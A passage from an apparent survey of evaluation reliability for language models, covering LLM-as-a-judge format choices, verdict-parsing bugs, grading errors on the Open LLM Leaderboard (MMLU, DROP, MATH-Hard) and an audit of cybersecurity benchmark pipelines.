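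Most of the changes occurred in close calls. Among prompts that were exactly tied in a separate run, 43.4% changed outcome on a rerun, compared with about 5% of those with the largest margins. The 21.2% figure is probably higher than usual because Yorke chose two models with nearly equal scores, which makes close calls common. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) repeated the judging ten times with four judges and found rerun noise between 0.13% and 9.7%, depending on the judge and benchmark. Some of those rates may be too low because the hosting service may have returned stored replies to repeated calls.

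The table compares four of Yorke's setups with the default. The excess flip rate is the flip rate minus the average rerun noise of the two setups being compared. For the label-only setup, it is 41.6 − (21.2 + 5.6) / 2 = 28.2.

| Change from the default | Score change | Outcomes changed | Rerun noise of the new setup | Excess flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding description added | +0.47 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 points |
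| Accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 points |
| Label only | −4.09 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 points |
| Accuracy first and label only | −3.96 | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 points |

Putting accuracy first changed more than a quarter of the outcomes, but plain reruns would produce three quarters as many changes. The coding description had a measurable effect only on the mathematics prompts, where it was wrong. Of the three choices, only the output format had a large effect on both the outcomes and the score.

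### How much of the effect comes from the output format

The label-only prompt in the default criteria also no longer tells the judge to write its own answer first, compare the two answers with it, and correct any mistakes. The 28.2 points and the 4.09 points therefore measure the combined effect of the label-only format and the missing instructions.

Yorke also averaged over the four pairs of setups that differ only in the choice of output. Asking for the label alone lowered the score by 3.72 points on average, while the accuracy criteria lowered it by 0.30 and the coding description raised it by 0.36. Two of those four pairs are still affected by the missing instructions. The accuracy-first prompts give a cleaner comparison, because their label-only version drops only the request for analysis and a sentence about how to weigh helpfulness and safety. With those prompts, asking for the label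 alone lowered the score from 53.0 to 49.6 and raised the share of ties from 21.1% to 52.7%. Under Arena-Hard's criteria, ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. The fall in score is nearly as large without the other omissions, so the output format probably explains most of it. Yorke reports flips only relative to the default setup, so the 28.2 points can't be divided up the same way.

When the judge gave only a label, 31.4% of prompts became ties, 6.2% stopped being ties and only 4.0% switched from one winner to the other, compared with the default. A judge that writes no analysis may miss small differences, or it may report fewer that aren't real. The study has no human labels to settle this. In one case that Yorke could check by running code, an earlier run of the default setup gave a decisive win to a program that failed all three examples in the problem statement over one that passed them all.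 A later run of the same setup reversed the verdict.

The label-only setups were also much more repeatable, with rerun noise of 2.0% to 7.0%, against 17.7% to 21.2% for the setups with reasoning. A likely reason is that tiny numerical differences have many chances to change a long explanation, and the verdict depends on that text. Repeatable verdicts can still be inaccurate, since a judge that always called a tie would have no rerun noise.

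These results may not carry over to newer judges. GPT-4.1, from 2025, does no hidden reasoning before it replies, so a label-only format removes all of its written analysis. Many current models reason first and then write a short reply. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten such models judged whether 600 answers to difficult questions matched the reference answers. Lowering the reasoning effort from medium to low changed neither their accuracy nor their leniency. Comparing an answer with a reference is easier than choosing between two long answers, though, so the amount of reasoning may matter more in Arena-Hard.

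### Verdict first or explanation first

A judge's explanation can influence its verdict only if the explanation comes first. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats: explanation then verdict, verdict then explanation, and verdict alone. Two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and the larger GPT-OSS-20B, decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met written criteria. The majority vote of three stronger models served as the correct verdict.

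Giving the verdict before the explanation was the most accurate format in five of the eight settings. Judges accepted more answers this way than when they explained first, so they recognized more of the criteria that an answer met but caught fewer of the ones it failed. Another model, used as an auditor, rated the explanation as supporting the verdict more often in seven of the eight settings. This is weak evidence that the verdicts were better, because a judge can write an explanation to fit any verdict it has already given. Giving the verdict alone was the most repeatable format, as in Yorke's experiment.

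A judge that writes its verdict before its explanation has no written explanation at that point, and neither does a judge that gives only a verdict. Any difference between their verdicts must therefore come from the wording of the prompt or from chance.

Zhang and colleagues also used the verdicts as rewards to train small models. The models trained with verdict-first judges scored highest, or tied for highest, in all eight tests with Qwen2.5-3B as the judge but in only four of eight with GPT-OSS-20B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's own inaccurate explanation can mislead it. Many of the score gaps are smaller than the variation between repeated training runs, so the verdict-first advantage is uncertain even for the small judge.

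*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), an earlier study, found a benefit from explaining first. Judges told to give the verdict without an explanation were generally less consistent on the easier of two test sets. On the harder set, weaker models often got much worse, while a few of the strongest stayed the same or improved slightly. Neither order is best for all judges, and changing the order in a pipeline is likely to change some verdicts.

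### Numbers, labels and yes or no

The rating scale can also shift a judge's scores. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had the ten judges rate the sentiment or toxicity of sentences on four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100), then converted every rating to the 1-to-7 scale and compared it with human ratings. Most judges came close to the human ratings, with an average bias of 0.11 points, but changing only the scale could shift a judge's bias by up to 0.93 points.

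The scale from −3 to 3 caused the largest error, overstating toxicity by an average of 0.31 points. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think this happened because judges read zero as "neutral" instead of as the middle of the scale. If a judge gives a harmless sentence a 0, that score converts to a 4, while a human would have given the sentence a 1. Longer prompts that explained the points on the scale reduced the error.

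Zhang and colleagues compared True or False verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B in three of four settings but lowered that of GPT-OSS-20B in all four. The ratings were still generally more useful as training rewards, because they gave fewer answers the same reward. A finer scale can help training even if it doesn't make the judge more accurate.

Different types of verdict can also appear to contradict each other. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Gemma-3-12B compared two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. Asked to rate their similarity from 1 to 5, it gave 3. Asked whether they were similar, it answered "No". The paper treats this as an inconsistency, although both answers could be consistent if the threshold for "similar" was high.

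To find out where such differences arise, the researchers looked inside five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, whose components pass information to later components. For each task, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts, one that should receive a high rating and one that should receive a low rating, and traced the connections that carried the difference to the output. They then repeated this with the same content, but asked for a yes-or-no answer or a similar label instead of a rating.

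Feldhus and colleagues call the components that appeared in both traces the Latent Evaluator, because they seem to form the judgment whatever the output format. The components that appeared in only one trace, mostly in the last layers, are called Task Formatters, and they turn the judgment into a rating or a label. In one comparison on Gemma-3-12B, 17 attention heads (components that move information between words) appeared in at least one trace. Three appeared in both, nine only in the rating trace and five only in the classification trace.

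The researchers then tested whether the shared part carries the judgment. They recorded its activity while the model processed a prompt that deserved five stars, then copied that activity into the same model as it processed a yes-or-no prompt with a natural answer of "No". If the shared part carries the judgment and the formatter can read it, the answer should change to "Yes". The table shows how often it did. A dagger marks results from 26 pairs or fewer.

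| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 100.0%† | 91.7%† | 14.9% | 0.0% | 25.0%† |
| Logical inference | 99.1% | 4.0% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Similarity | 100.0% | 5.1% | 50.0% | 96.8% | – |
| Review sentiment | 66.4% | 31.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Better of two answers | 100.0% | 41.2% | 7.7%† | 5.3%† | 22.2%† |

The transfer nearly always worked in Qwen2.5-7B, except on review sentiment. Of the 19 results for the other four models, only two are above 90% and 11 are below 10%. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the models form a stable judgment but that the output parts often fail to turn it into an answer. They note that the inference task has three labels, which may split the transferred signal.

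The researchers acknowledge that a transfer may also fail because the activity of the shared part differs between the two formats, which would mean the judgment isn't stable. Their main evidence against this is that adjusting a single internal direction, instead of copying the whole pattern of activity, still moved the output. So successful transfers show that a judgment formed for one format can drive a verdict in another, but failed ones don't show which part is at fault. The experiment is also weak evidence of how often a large commercial judge would give conflicting verdicts, because it covers only small open models and deliberately altered prompts.

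*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) supports part of this account with a larger set of models. Across 41 judges, changes to internal activity typically began to flip the verdict about 58% of the way through the layers, before the verdict could be read from that activity. The paper also reports results for probes, which are small classifiers trained on the internal activity of 50 judges. On one benchmark, the best kind of probe was 90.7% accurate, compared with 68.4% for the judges' own verdicts averaged over both answer orders. On another, the probe was slightly less accurate than the verdicts. A probe trained on labelled examples can learn patterns that the judge doesn't use, so a large gap doesn't prove that the output format lost the information.

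Evaluators who can see token probabilities can also recover some detail without looking inside the model. Suppose a judge gives the rating 3 a probability of 0.40, 4 a probability of 0.35 and 5 a probability of 0.25. It will write 3, but the probability-weighted average is 3.85. Feldhus and colleagues found that this average worked better than their internal reading for rating reviews from 1 to 5. On small sets of preference judgments, the internal reading beat the written rating in four of the five models.

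### Replies without a readable verdict

In a pilot run, Ayyagari asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to explain its choice and then answer A, B or tie in free text. The parser found no verdict in about 24% of the replies, so the pipeline lost those verdicts. With the same prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost no parsing failures.

Gemini's failed replies reached the 4,096-token limit before the verdict, so the missing verdicts had little to do with how it wrote A or B. Explanations for this prompt usually take a few hundred tokens, and Ayyagari attributes the long ones to a known fault in which a model keeps repeating the same text. The pilot also gave Gemini the smallest reasoning allowance it accepts, which probably made the fault more likely. The 24% failure rate is therefore not normal for this judge.

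For the main experiment, Ayyagari switched to schema-constrained output, and at least 99.8% of the verdicts were valid for every judge and benchmark. *ClaimDB* (2026) explains that the evaluator usually supplies a schema, which is a formal description of the permitted JSON. Before the model chooses each token, the software rules out every token that would break it. If the verdict field may contain only `A`, `B` or `tie`, the judge can't write "Response A" or "both are good" there. Some agent frameworks instead tell the model in the prompt to give its final answer through a particular tool, which *ClaimDB* calls brittle because the model can ignore the instruction.

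A schema doesn't stop a judge from repeating itself in the explanation field until it reaches the length limit. Ayyagari's schema still put the explanation before the verdict, so such a reply would have no verdict. He therefore infers that the schema also made the repetition less likely, but the experiment doesn't isolate the reason.

Evaluators can sometimes get readable verdicts without a schema, depending on the judge. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) asked a judge for JSON in the prompt and parsed the first part of each reply between curly brackets. This worked for all 72,620 replies. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 mostly small or older models on four formats. Models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably put a verdict in double brackets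 or included a JSON object somewhere in the reply, but few consistently returned only JSON. Asking for the verdict at the end also gave inconsistent results.

Biskupski and Kleber then dropped most models that failed to include valid JSON in at least 90% of replies. They kept Gemini 1.5 Pro, which left out closing brackets and added stray spaces, by changing their parser to accept those mistakes. They had excluded the other models under the stricter parser, so their final selection depends partly on which model's mistakes they chose to repair.

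Enforcing a schema does not always help. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested enforcement on 115 tasks that involved extracting information from audio. The share of replies that passed its JSON check rose from 86.0% to 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 77.3% to 86.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. The accuracy of the extracted values changed by at most 3.3 points. A judge's verdict usually needs a much simpler schema, so these failure rates probably overstate the risk for judging.

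Forcing a format might also change the judgment itself. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested whether emotional stories swayed eight models approving or denying requests. The stories changed the decisions by −0.8 percentage points when the models answered in free text and by −0.5 when they answered in JSON, a negligible difference. The parser could read every free-text decision but only 96.0% of the JSON ones. But the averages could match even if many individual decisions differed, as in Yorke's reruns. Ayyagari did not send the same judge the same items with and without a schema under otherwise identical settings, so his results don't measure the schema's effect on verdicts either.

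### Replies that the parser misreads

Evaluators can count invalid verdicts, but a misread verdict looks like any other result. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, studied whether small models abandon correct answers when a user objects. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled each answer CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. In the first pilot, the parser counted 190 answers as correct, ten as retracted, and none as incorrect or unclear.

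The counts implied that a model with only 1.5 billion parameters had at first answered every trivia question correctly, but the researchers had already read some of its wrong answers. The parser checked for CORRECT first and found it inside every INCORRECT, so it counted wrong answers as right. The researchers fixed the parser by matching whole words and checking for INCORRECT first. They had stored the models' answers, so they only had to repeat the grading, which took minutes.

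Matching whole words can still misread a verdict, since "not correct" contains the whole word "correct". *SLMJury* (2026) uses a parser with six levels. It looks first for a verdict in a LaTeX box, then in bold, then after a label such as "verdict:", and so on. If none of the more specific patterns match, it takes the last "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the reply. This fallback doesn't find "correct" inside "incorrect", but it could still turn "this is not correct" into a pass. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for judges in several languages, uses a stricter parser that never infers a verdict from free text and marks conflicting verdicts and unfilled templates such as "A/B/Tie" as invalid. It reports how often each judge follows the requested format exactly and, separately, how often it gives a valid verdict in any recognized form.

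When a reply contains several possible verdicts, the parser must also choose one. *The Judge Didn't Move The Score. The Parser Did*, a talk abstract by Gilda, describes a test on 60 tasks from MASK, a public benchmark. Four judges graded each task three times, for 720 gradings, and agreed on every verdict in every run. But the benchmark's parser took the first line that began with "Answer:", and some replies began by quoting the question, so the parser read the quotation as the verdict. Taking the last such line instead changed nine verdicts, three from GPT-4o and six from a Gemini model.

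Nine in 720 is 1.25%, but the nine changes may not be independent. Each judge graded every task three times with the same result, so the changes could come from as few as three replies, each repeated in all three runs. Gilda's description shows that the parser can matter when the choice of judge doesn't, but it is too brief to show how common this is. Yorke's parser also takes the last match, so if a judge discusses several labels, the parser records the one it settles on. That rule would fail if a judge gave its verdict first and then mentioned the other labels in its explanation.

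Some pipelines replace an unreadable verdict with a default, which can produce a misleading result. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), pairs of judges debated which of two answers was better. When Qwen3-1.7B debated with GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the final decision. But the code recorded any unreadable verdict in the first round as "A", and replaced any unreadable verdict in later rounds with the previous one. If Qwen3-1.7B's first-round replies were often unreadable, some of the gain could come from its later replies being readable.

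The researchers can't tell how often this happened because the program didn't save the raw replies or record which ones it failed to read. They therefore treat the result as a reason to keep better records, not as evidence that debate works.

Saved verdicts can also be out of date. Gulati and Wunder, who read verdicts from token probabilities, recalculated each judge's probability of answering YES and compared it with the value saved when the judge ran. This caught an old file of verdicts that every check of the settings and version numbers had missed, because those checks didn't look at the file's contents.

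## Scoring errors found on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Some of the grading errors described so far also affected the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available language models that ran from 2023 to 2025. Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models, built it after its researchers struggled to reproduce published scores. The leaderboard ran every model on the same questions with the same software. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, more than two million people visited it in ten months. In March 2025, burtenshaw described it as retired in a post on the company's site, and Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* team page lists it as an archived project that evaluated over 11,000 models.

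Using one setup for every model made the scores comparable, but a single grading fault could then affect the whole ranking. Hugging Face documented three such cases in detail.

### MMLU: what counts as the model's answer

In 2023, users noticed that the LLaMA models scored much lower on the leaderboard's version of MMLU than in the paper that introduced them. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to differences between three public programs for running the test. The LLaMA researchers had adapted the original code from the University of California, Berkeley, while the leaderboard used an evaluation harness from the non-profit group EleutherAI. The third program was Stanford's HELM.

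| | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening line naming the subject | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Question:" before the question | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Choices:" before the options | No | No | Yes |
| What the program scores | Probabilities of the letters A to D | The letter the model writes | Probability of each full option, letter and text |

The original code compares only the probabilities of the four letters and picks the highest. A model can therefore get credit even if it would have written "Zygote". HELM picks the most probable next token overall, so it would give the same model no credit.

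The harness scored each complete option, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch", by adding up the log probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. Each extra token can only lower that total. If one option has two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and another has ten tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, the totals correspond to probabilities of 0.25 and 0.11, so the short option wins. If the program divides each total by the number of tokens, the long option wins.

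Hugging Face ran eight models through all three programs. The table shows the scores of six of them, in percent.

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

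Falcon 40B ranked first under the harness and third under the other two programs. Relative to the original code, the harness scored LLaMA 65B about 15 points lower and Falcon 7B almost 10 points higher, so its grading was not simply stricter.

The comparison doesn't isolate the scoring method, because the prompts differed too. HELM's rule requires the correct letter to be the most probable of all tokens, while the original rule requires it only to be the most probable of the four letters, so HELM's rule could never give a higher score on identical prompts. Yet Falcon 7B scored 2.4 points higher with HELM, so the prompt or some other detail of the setup must have helped it. The much larger gaps between the harness and the other two implementations probably come mostly from the harness scoring whole options.

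The harness's maintainers and volunteers rewrote its MMLU code to match the original implementation, and Hugging Face began running all the models again. Hugging Face didn't claim the original method was best for every model. Limiting the answer to four letters gives the model a hint, which may help weak models too much.

The original method can also fail badly on newer models. Verma tested one model, recorded as Qwen3-14B, on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways. In two runs, the model wrote its answer after a chat template, which adds markers separating the user's turns from the model's. It scored 77.20% with no worked examples and 75.20% with five. A third run compared the probabilities of the options after a plain prompt with five examples and scored 75.80%. The fourth compared the probabilities of the answer letters at the first position after a chat template and scored 21.10%, below the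 25% expected from guessing.

The fourth method assumes that the reply starts with the answer letter. A chat model may start with an introductory phrase or its reasoning instead, and then the letter probabilities at that position are a poor guide to which option it would choose. When Verma repeated the comparison on two other models, the gap between written-answer and letter-probability scores was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 points for Mistral-7B, so no fixed correction could convert one kind of score into the other. Verma didn't establish why the gaps differ so much. Even the three methods that worked were two points apart, which is enough to reorder models with similar scores.

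### DROP: a line break after the right number

In November 2023, Hugging Face added three benchmarks to the leaderboard. In one of them, DROP, models read a paragraph and answer questions that require steps such as counting or subtracting. DROP scores the short answers with a version of token F1. Most models scored below 10 out of 100, and for most of them the score had little relation to their results on the other benchmarks.

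Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard: DROP deep dive* follows one answer through the scoring code. The reference answer was `10`. The model wrote `10`, then two line breaks, then "Passage: The 2011 census recorded a population of 1,001,360". It had answered correctly, then begun inventing another question in the style of the examples in its prompt. The table shows what the normalizer did to the start of this output, with `\n` standing for a line break.

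| Step | Output | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Before normalization | `10\n\nPassage:` | `10` |
| Split at separators such as spaces and hyphens | `10\n\nPassage:` | `10` |
| Remove punctuation | `10\n\nPassage` | `10` |
| Rewrite numbers as decimals | `10\n\nPassage` | `10.0` |
| Clean up case and whitespace | `10`, `passage` | `10.0` |

The grading code didn't split text at line breaks, so the number in `10\n\nPassage` stayed attached to the next word. The code couldn't read this as a number and left it unchanged, but it converted the reference answer to `10.0`. The last step separated `10` from `passage` after the number conversion had already run. The output and the reference therefore had no word in common, and the correct answer scored zero.

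Even with the normalizer repaired and `10.0` matching, F1 would have been only 2 × 1 / (7 + 1) = 0.25, because the output's final word list had seven entries. The harness stopped the model only at its first period. A user had pointed this out in the thread under clefourrier's *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023), with an example in which Mistral 7B answered the first question correctly and then started on a passage about a basketball team. Better models were more likely to imitate the format of the examples, so they lost more points.

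The same stop rule cut off decimals, so a model that was about to write `12.25` stopped at `12`. None of the five models that Hugging Face and the evaluation group Zeno examined got any decimal answers right.

Hugging Face tried to fix the scores by keeping only the text before the first line break in each stored output and scoring it again. The new scores correlated well with the models' other results. But in 10% of cases, the reference was a decimal number and the output was its correct beginning, cut off at the decimal point, so re-scoring couldn't restore the missing digits. Including other answers that might have been cut short or damaged by the normalizer, Hugging Face estimated that it would have to rerun more than half of the examples. It said the whole November update had taken eight years of GPU time, much of it on DROP (the launch announcement had said one year).

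The harness followed DROP's official scoring code closely, so a lasting fix required a new version of the benchmark's evaluation. Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard until someone wrote one. Stopping at a line break suits DROP because its answers are short.

GSM8K, added in the same update, had a similar problem. Its stop string was a colon, so a model that began its working with a phrase like "Let's calculate:" would have stopped there. Some models, mostly from the company 01-ai, scored zero on GSM8K but did well on a harder mathematics test the following year.

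Some of the variation in DROP scores came from batch size, the number of questions a model processes at once, rather than from the scoring rules. In the thread *drop score unreproducable in local server*, a user reports an F1 of 0.206 with a batch size of two and 0.146 with a batch size of eight. Hugging Face replied that batch size is known to change scores on tests in which models write out their answers, and that it always used a batch size of one.

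### MATH-Hard: one required closing sentence

Hugging Face relaunched the leaderboard in June 2024 with six harder benchmarks. One was MATH-Hard, the 1,324 hardest problems in the MATH test set. The prompt included five solved examples, each ending with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The grader extracted the model's answer from the same wording, converted it with SymPy and compared it with the reference. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) gives examples of failures at each step.

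| Step that failed | What the grader received | Old grader | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | `Concluding he has \boxed{5} cars` | Nothing found | 5 |
| Conversion | `The final answer is $2x + 4y + z - 19 = 0$. I hope it is correct.` | 0 | The full equation |
| Comparison | `k = 1`, with reference `1` | Not equal | Equal |

In the second example, the model used the required closing sentence, but the grader kept only the zero from the right-hand side of the model's equation. The old grader also failed on intervals, matrices and percent signs.

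Hugging Face wanted MATH-Hard to measure mathematical ability, and the leaderboard already had a separate benchmark, IFEval, for following format instructions, although one could argue that a model shown the closing sentence five times should copy it.

In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced the old grader with Math-Verify by changing three lines of code, then re-evaluated all 3,751 models submitted since June 2024. Models solved 61 more problems on average, a gain of 4.66 percentage points, but some groups gained much more. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled. Scores for DeepSeek models nearly tripled because these models usually put their answers in a `\boxed{}` expression that the old grader couldn't extract. On the two algebra topics, a few models gained nearly 90 points.

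The top 20 for mathematics changed almost completely, and Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the front. In the overall ranking, which averages all six benchmarks, the top four stayed the same, but many models rose by 200 places or more.

Hugging Face didn't check a sample of the new verdicts against human labels, and a checker that accepted wrong answers would also raise scores, so the rise alone doesn't prove that the new scores are more accurate. The evidence that most of the change was a correction is the printed examples and the scores Qwen's developers had reported, which were much higher than the leaderboard's.

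The old grader may also have led Hugging Face to a wrong conclusion about chat training. At the June 2024 launch, Hugging Face observed that chat models sometimes scored much lower on MATH than their base models, and suggested that some chat training harms mathematical ability by making models too wordy. But chat models are also more likely to end an answer in their own way instead of copying the examples, so the sentence the old grader required could explain at least part of the drop.

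### How the errors came to light

In each case, someone could compare the score with another result. The LLaMA paper reported a higher MMLU score, the DROP scores didn't fit the models' other results, and Qwen's developers had published higher mathematics scores. An error of one or two points, or one that raised a model's score to a plausible level, would probably have gone unnoticed.

The three cases show that grading errors can change the order of a widely used ranking, but they don't show how common such errors are. Estimating the rate requires systematically checking many answers, as Huang and colleagues did when they compared three checkers.

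Before the June 2024 launch, Hugging Face spent a couple of weeks manually checking the benchmark code and the models' outputs, and it fixed several overly strict stop strings. The review missed the fault in the MATH-Hard grader, which stayed in the ranking for about eight months.

### Errors in Math-Verify

Hugging Face announced that Math-Verify had completely fixed the problems it listed, but later tests found others. Xin found that Math-Verify's default setting rejects about a fifth of answers rewritten in equivalent forms. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that Math-Verify can misjudge answers in unusual formats and problems with several answers, and notes that its details changed between versions. The Skywork team also found that parsing the reference answer can alter it, so their pipeline first parses only the model's answer, compares the result with the unparsed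 reference as a string, and calls Math-Verify's comparison only if the two differ.

Munjal and colleagues inspected individual verdicts on MATH-500 and found that Math-Verify had rejected the answer `\dfrac{1}{4}` when the reference was `\frac{1}{4}`, although the standard grader accepted it. Both graders rejected "C" when the reference was `\text{(C)}`. Missing dollar signs may have caused the first error. According to the documentation for Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, the LaTeX parser finds an expression only inside markers such as dollar signs or `\boxed{}`. Munjal and colleagues took their answers from JSON fields, where a model could easily leave those markers out.

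Some of Math-Verify's rejections are deliberate. It accepts the interval (1, 2) when the reference is the inequality 1 < x < 2, but rejects the inequality when the reference is the interval. The developers chose this rule, which users can switch off, so that a model asked to solve an inequality can't earn credit by copying it from the question. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, counted a rejection of this kind by another checker as a false negative.

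## Audits of complete benchmark pipelines

People found the leaderboard errors because a score looked wrong. An audit instead checks every benchmark for the same list of faults, so it also shows where a fault is absent. Berriche and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions in 23 tasks. They tested ten models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, four general open models and four open models specialized for cybersecurity.

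### A score as the output of five stages

Berriche and colleagues write the score of model m on benchmark b as

S_b(m) = A_b(E_b(I_b(m, P_b(D_b))))

The formula reads from the inside out. D is the dataset, P turns each question into a prompt, I runs the model, E extracts and scores the answers, and A combines the results. Evaluators have to choose nine settings in this process.

| Stage | Settings |
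|---|---|
| Prompt (P) | Prompt template, chat formatting |
| Inference (I) | Decoding (how the model picks each token), maximum output length, stop sequences |
| Extraction and scoring (E) | Extraction rule, scoring rule, denominator policy |
| Aggregation (A) | Aggregation rule |

The researchers could test a change to E or A by re-scoring stored outputs, but they needed new outputs to test a change to P or I. Where neither was possible, they compared the affected model with the median of the unaffected models on the same questions. This "peer gap" is weaker evidence because it assumes the affected model would otherwise have done about as well as the others.

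Across eight benchmarks with nine settings each, the documentation matches the released code on 28 of the 72 entries, leaves 36 unspecified, and conflicts with the code on the other eight. For example, CyberMetric's paper specifies random sampling at a temperature of 1.0, but its released program sets no temperature. None of the benchmarks documents its stop sequences.

### Correct answers that a rule missed

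RedSage-Bench, which supplies 30,000 of the questions, computes three scores from the same responses, with no stated official score. The first is exact match. The second is prefix match, which requires only that the response begin with the correct letter. The third uses a pattern to find an answer in the response. The table shows the scores for seven of the ten models, in percent.

| Model | Exact match | Prefix match | Pattern search |
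|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.5 | 91.3 | 91.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.3 | 85.8 | 85.1 |
| RedSage-Qwen3 8B | 10.8 | 86.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 2.1 | 45.6 | 45.7 |
| Primus-Merged 8B | 0.3 | 80.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25.5 |

Primus-Merged often gave the correct letter and then kept writing, so it scored 0.3% under one rule and 80.0% under another. RedSage-Qwen3, which the benchmark's creators built, ranks seventh under exact match and ties for fourth under prefix match. The responses are identical in every column, so these are encoding effects in the strict sense. The two hosted models' scores always stay within a point, so the problem mostly affects smaller open models that don't follow the requested format.

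The researchers collected these responses without the benchmark's newline stop, which would have cut off any explanation that began on a new line. Exact match may therefore be less harsh in the pipeline the benchmark's creators intended.

The part of a response that an extractor reads can also affect which answer it finds. One CTI-Bench task asks for a CVSS vector, a standard code for the severity of a software flaw, such as `CVSS:3.1/AV:N/AC:L/...`. The prompt asks for the vector on the last line, but the released extractor takes the last vector anywhere in the response. AthenaBench's extractor for a similar task reads only the last line. Berriche and colleagues applied both rules to the same CTI-Bench responses. At least one rule found a vector in 7,142 responses, and the two rules disagreed on 30.4% of those. They disagreed on 96.5% for Primus-Merged, which tended to go on to other subjects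 after answering. These percentages measure how often the rules disagreed, not how much scores fell.

On SECURE, Primus-Merged often repeated the list of options before answering, and the extractor took the first letter, which was the label of the first option. The model scored 48 points below its peers. But SECURE comes without an extractor, and Berriche and colleagues wrote this one, so the gap partly reflects their reconstruction of the grading.

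### Answers that the models never wrote

Some of the largest effects came from faults that no grader could correct. On RedSage-Bench, Qwen3.6 scored 0.0% with the newline stop rule and 85.9% in the repaired run, gaining 81.4 to 90.1 points on each of the five tasks. The repair also raised the output limit from 100 to 2,048 tokens, so the gain can't be credited to the stop rule alone.

CyberMetric's prompt ends with "Always return in this format: 'ANSWER: X'", where X stands for a letter. Gemma-4 copied the X on 404 of the 500 questions. Foundation-Sec returned nothing on 490 and Primus-Nemotron nothing on 401, while Primus-Merged continued the instructions on 343 instead of answering. The extractor accepts only a letter from A to D, so it counted these responses as wrong. None of them contained an answer to recover, so the problem is how the prompt presents the task, not how the grader reads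 the reply. Foundation-Sec's peer gap was 90.9 points (1.0% against 91.9%). It scored 85.2% with a reworded prompt and the audit's other standard settings, so the peer gap somewhat overstates the loss.

Sampling had a similar effect on the same benchmark. When the researchers replaced greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, with the random sampling described in CyberMetric's paper, Primus-Merged's score rose from 17.2% to 57.2%. The verdict changed on 274 questions, with 237 gains and 37 losses. Most of the gains came because the model produced the required answer line more often.

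SecEval limits answers to five tokens, but the service that hosted GPT-5.4 requires a limit of at least 16 and rejected all 2,189 requests. The pipeline stored the error messages as if they were answers, and the extractor found enough stray letters in them to give GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With the limit raised to 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

### Unreadable answers and the denominator

Let n be the number of questions, v the number of answers the pipeline can read, and c the number it marks correct. Some benchmarks report c/v and others c/n. The two are related by

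c/n = (c/v) × (v/n)

so they differ only by the share of readable answers. Gemma-4's 100.0% on a CTI-Bench task, from two readable answers in 1,000, is the extreme case. It gave some kind of reply to 945 of the other questions, but none contained the type of identifier that the task asked for. Berriche and colleagues list 19 combinations of model and task in which the two policies differ by more than five points. The table shows five of them, with the score that the same model got when the researchers generated new answers and graded them with their standardized pipeline.

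| Model | Task | c/v | c/n | Standardized pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | CTI-Bench, cause of a flaw | 100.0% | 0.2% | 70.9% |
| Primus-Nemotron | SECURE, types of weakness | 100.0% | 9.4% | 94.1% |
| Foundation-Sec | SECURE, true or false | 77.8% | 1.5% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3.3 | CTI-Bench, multiple choice | 66.1% | 24.7% | 65.6% |
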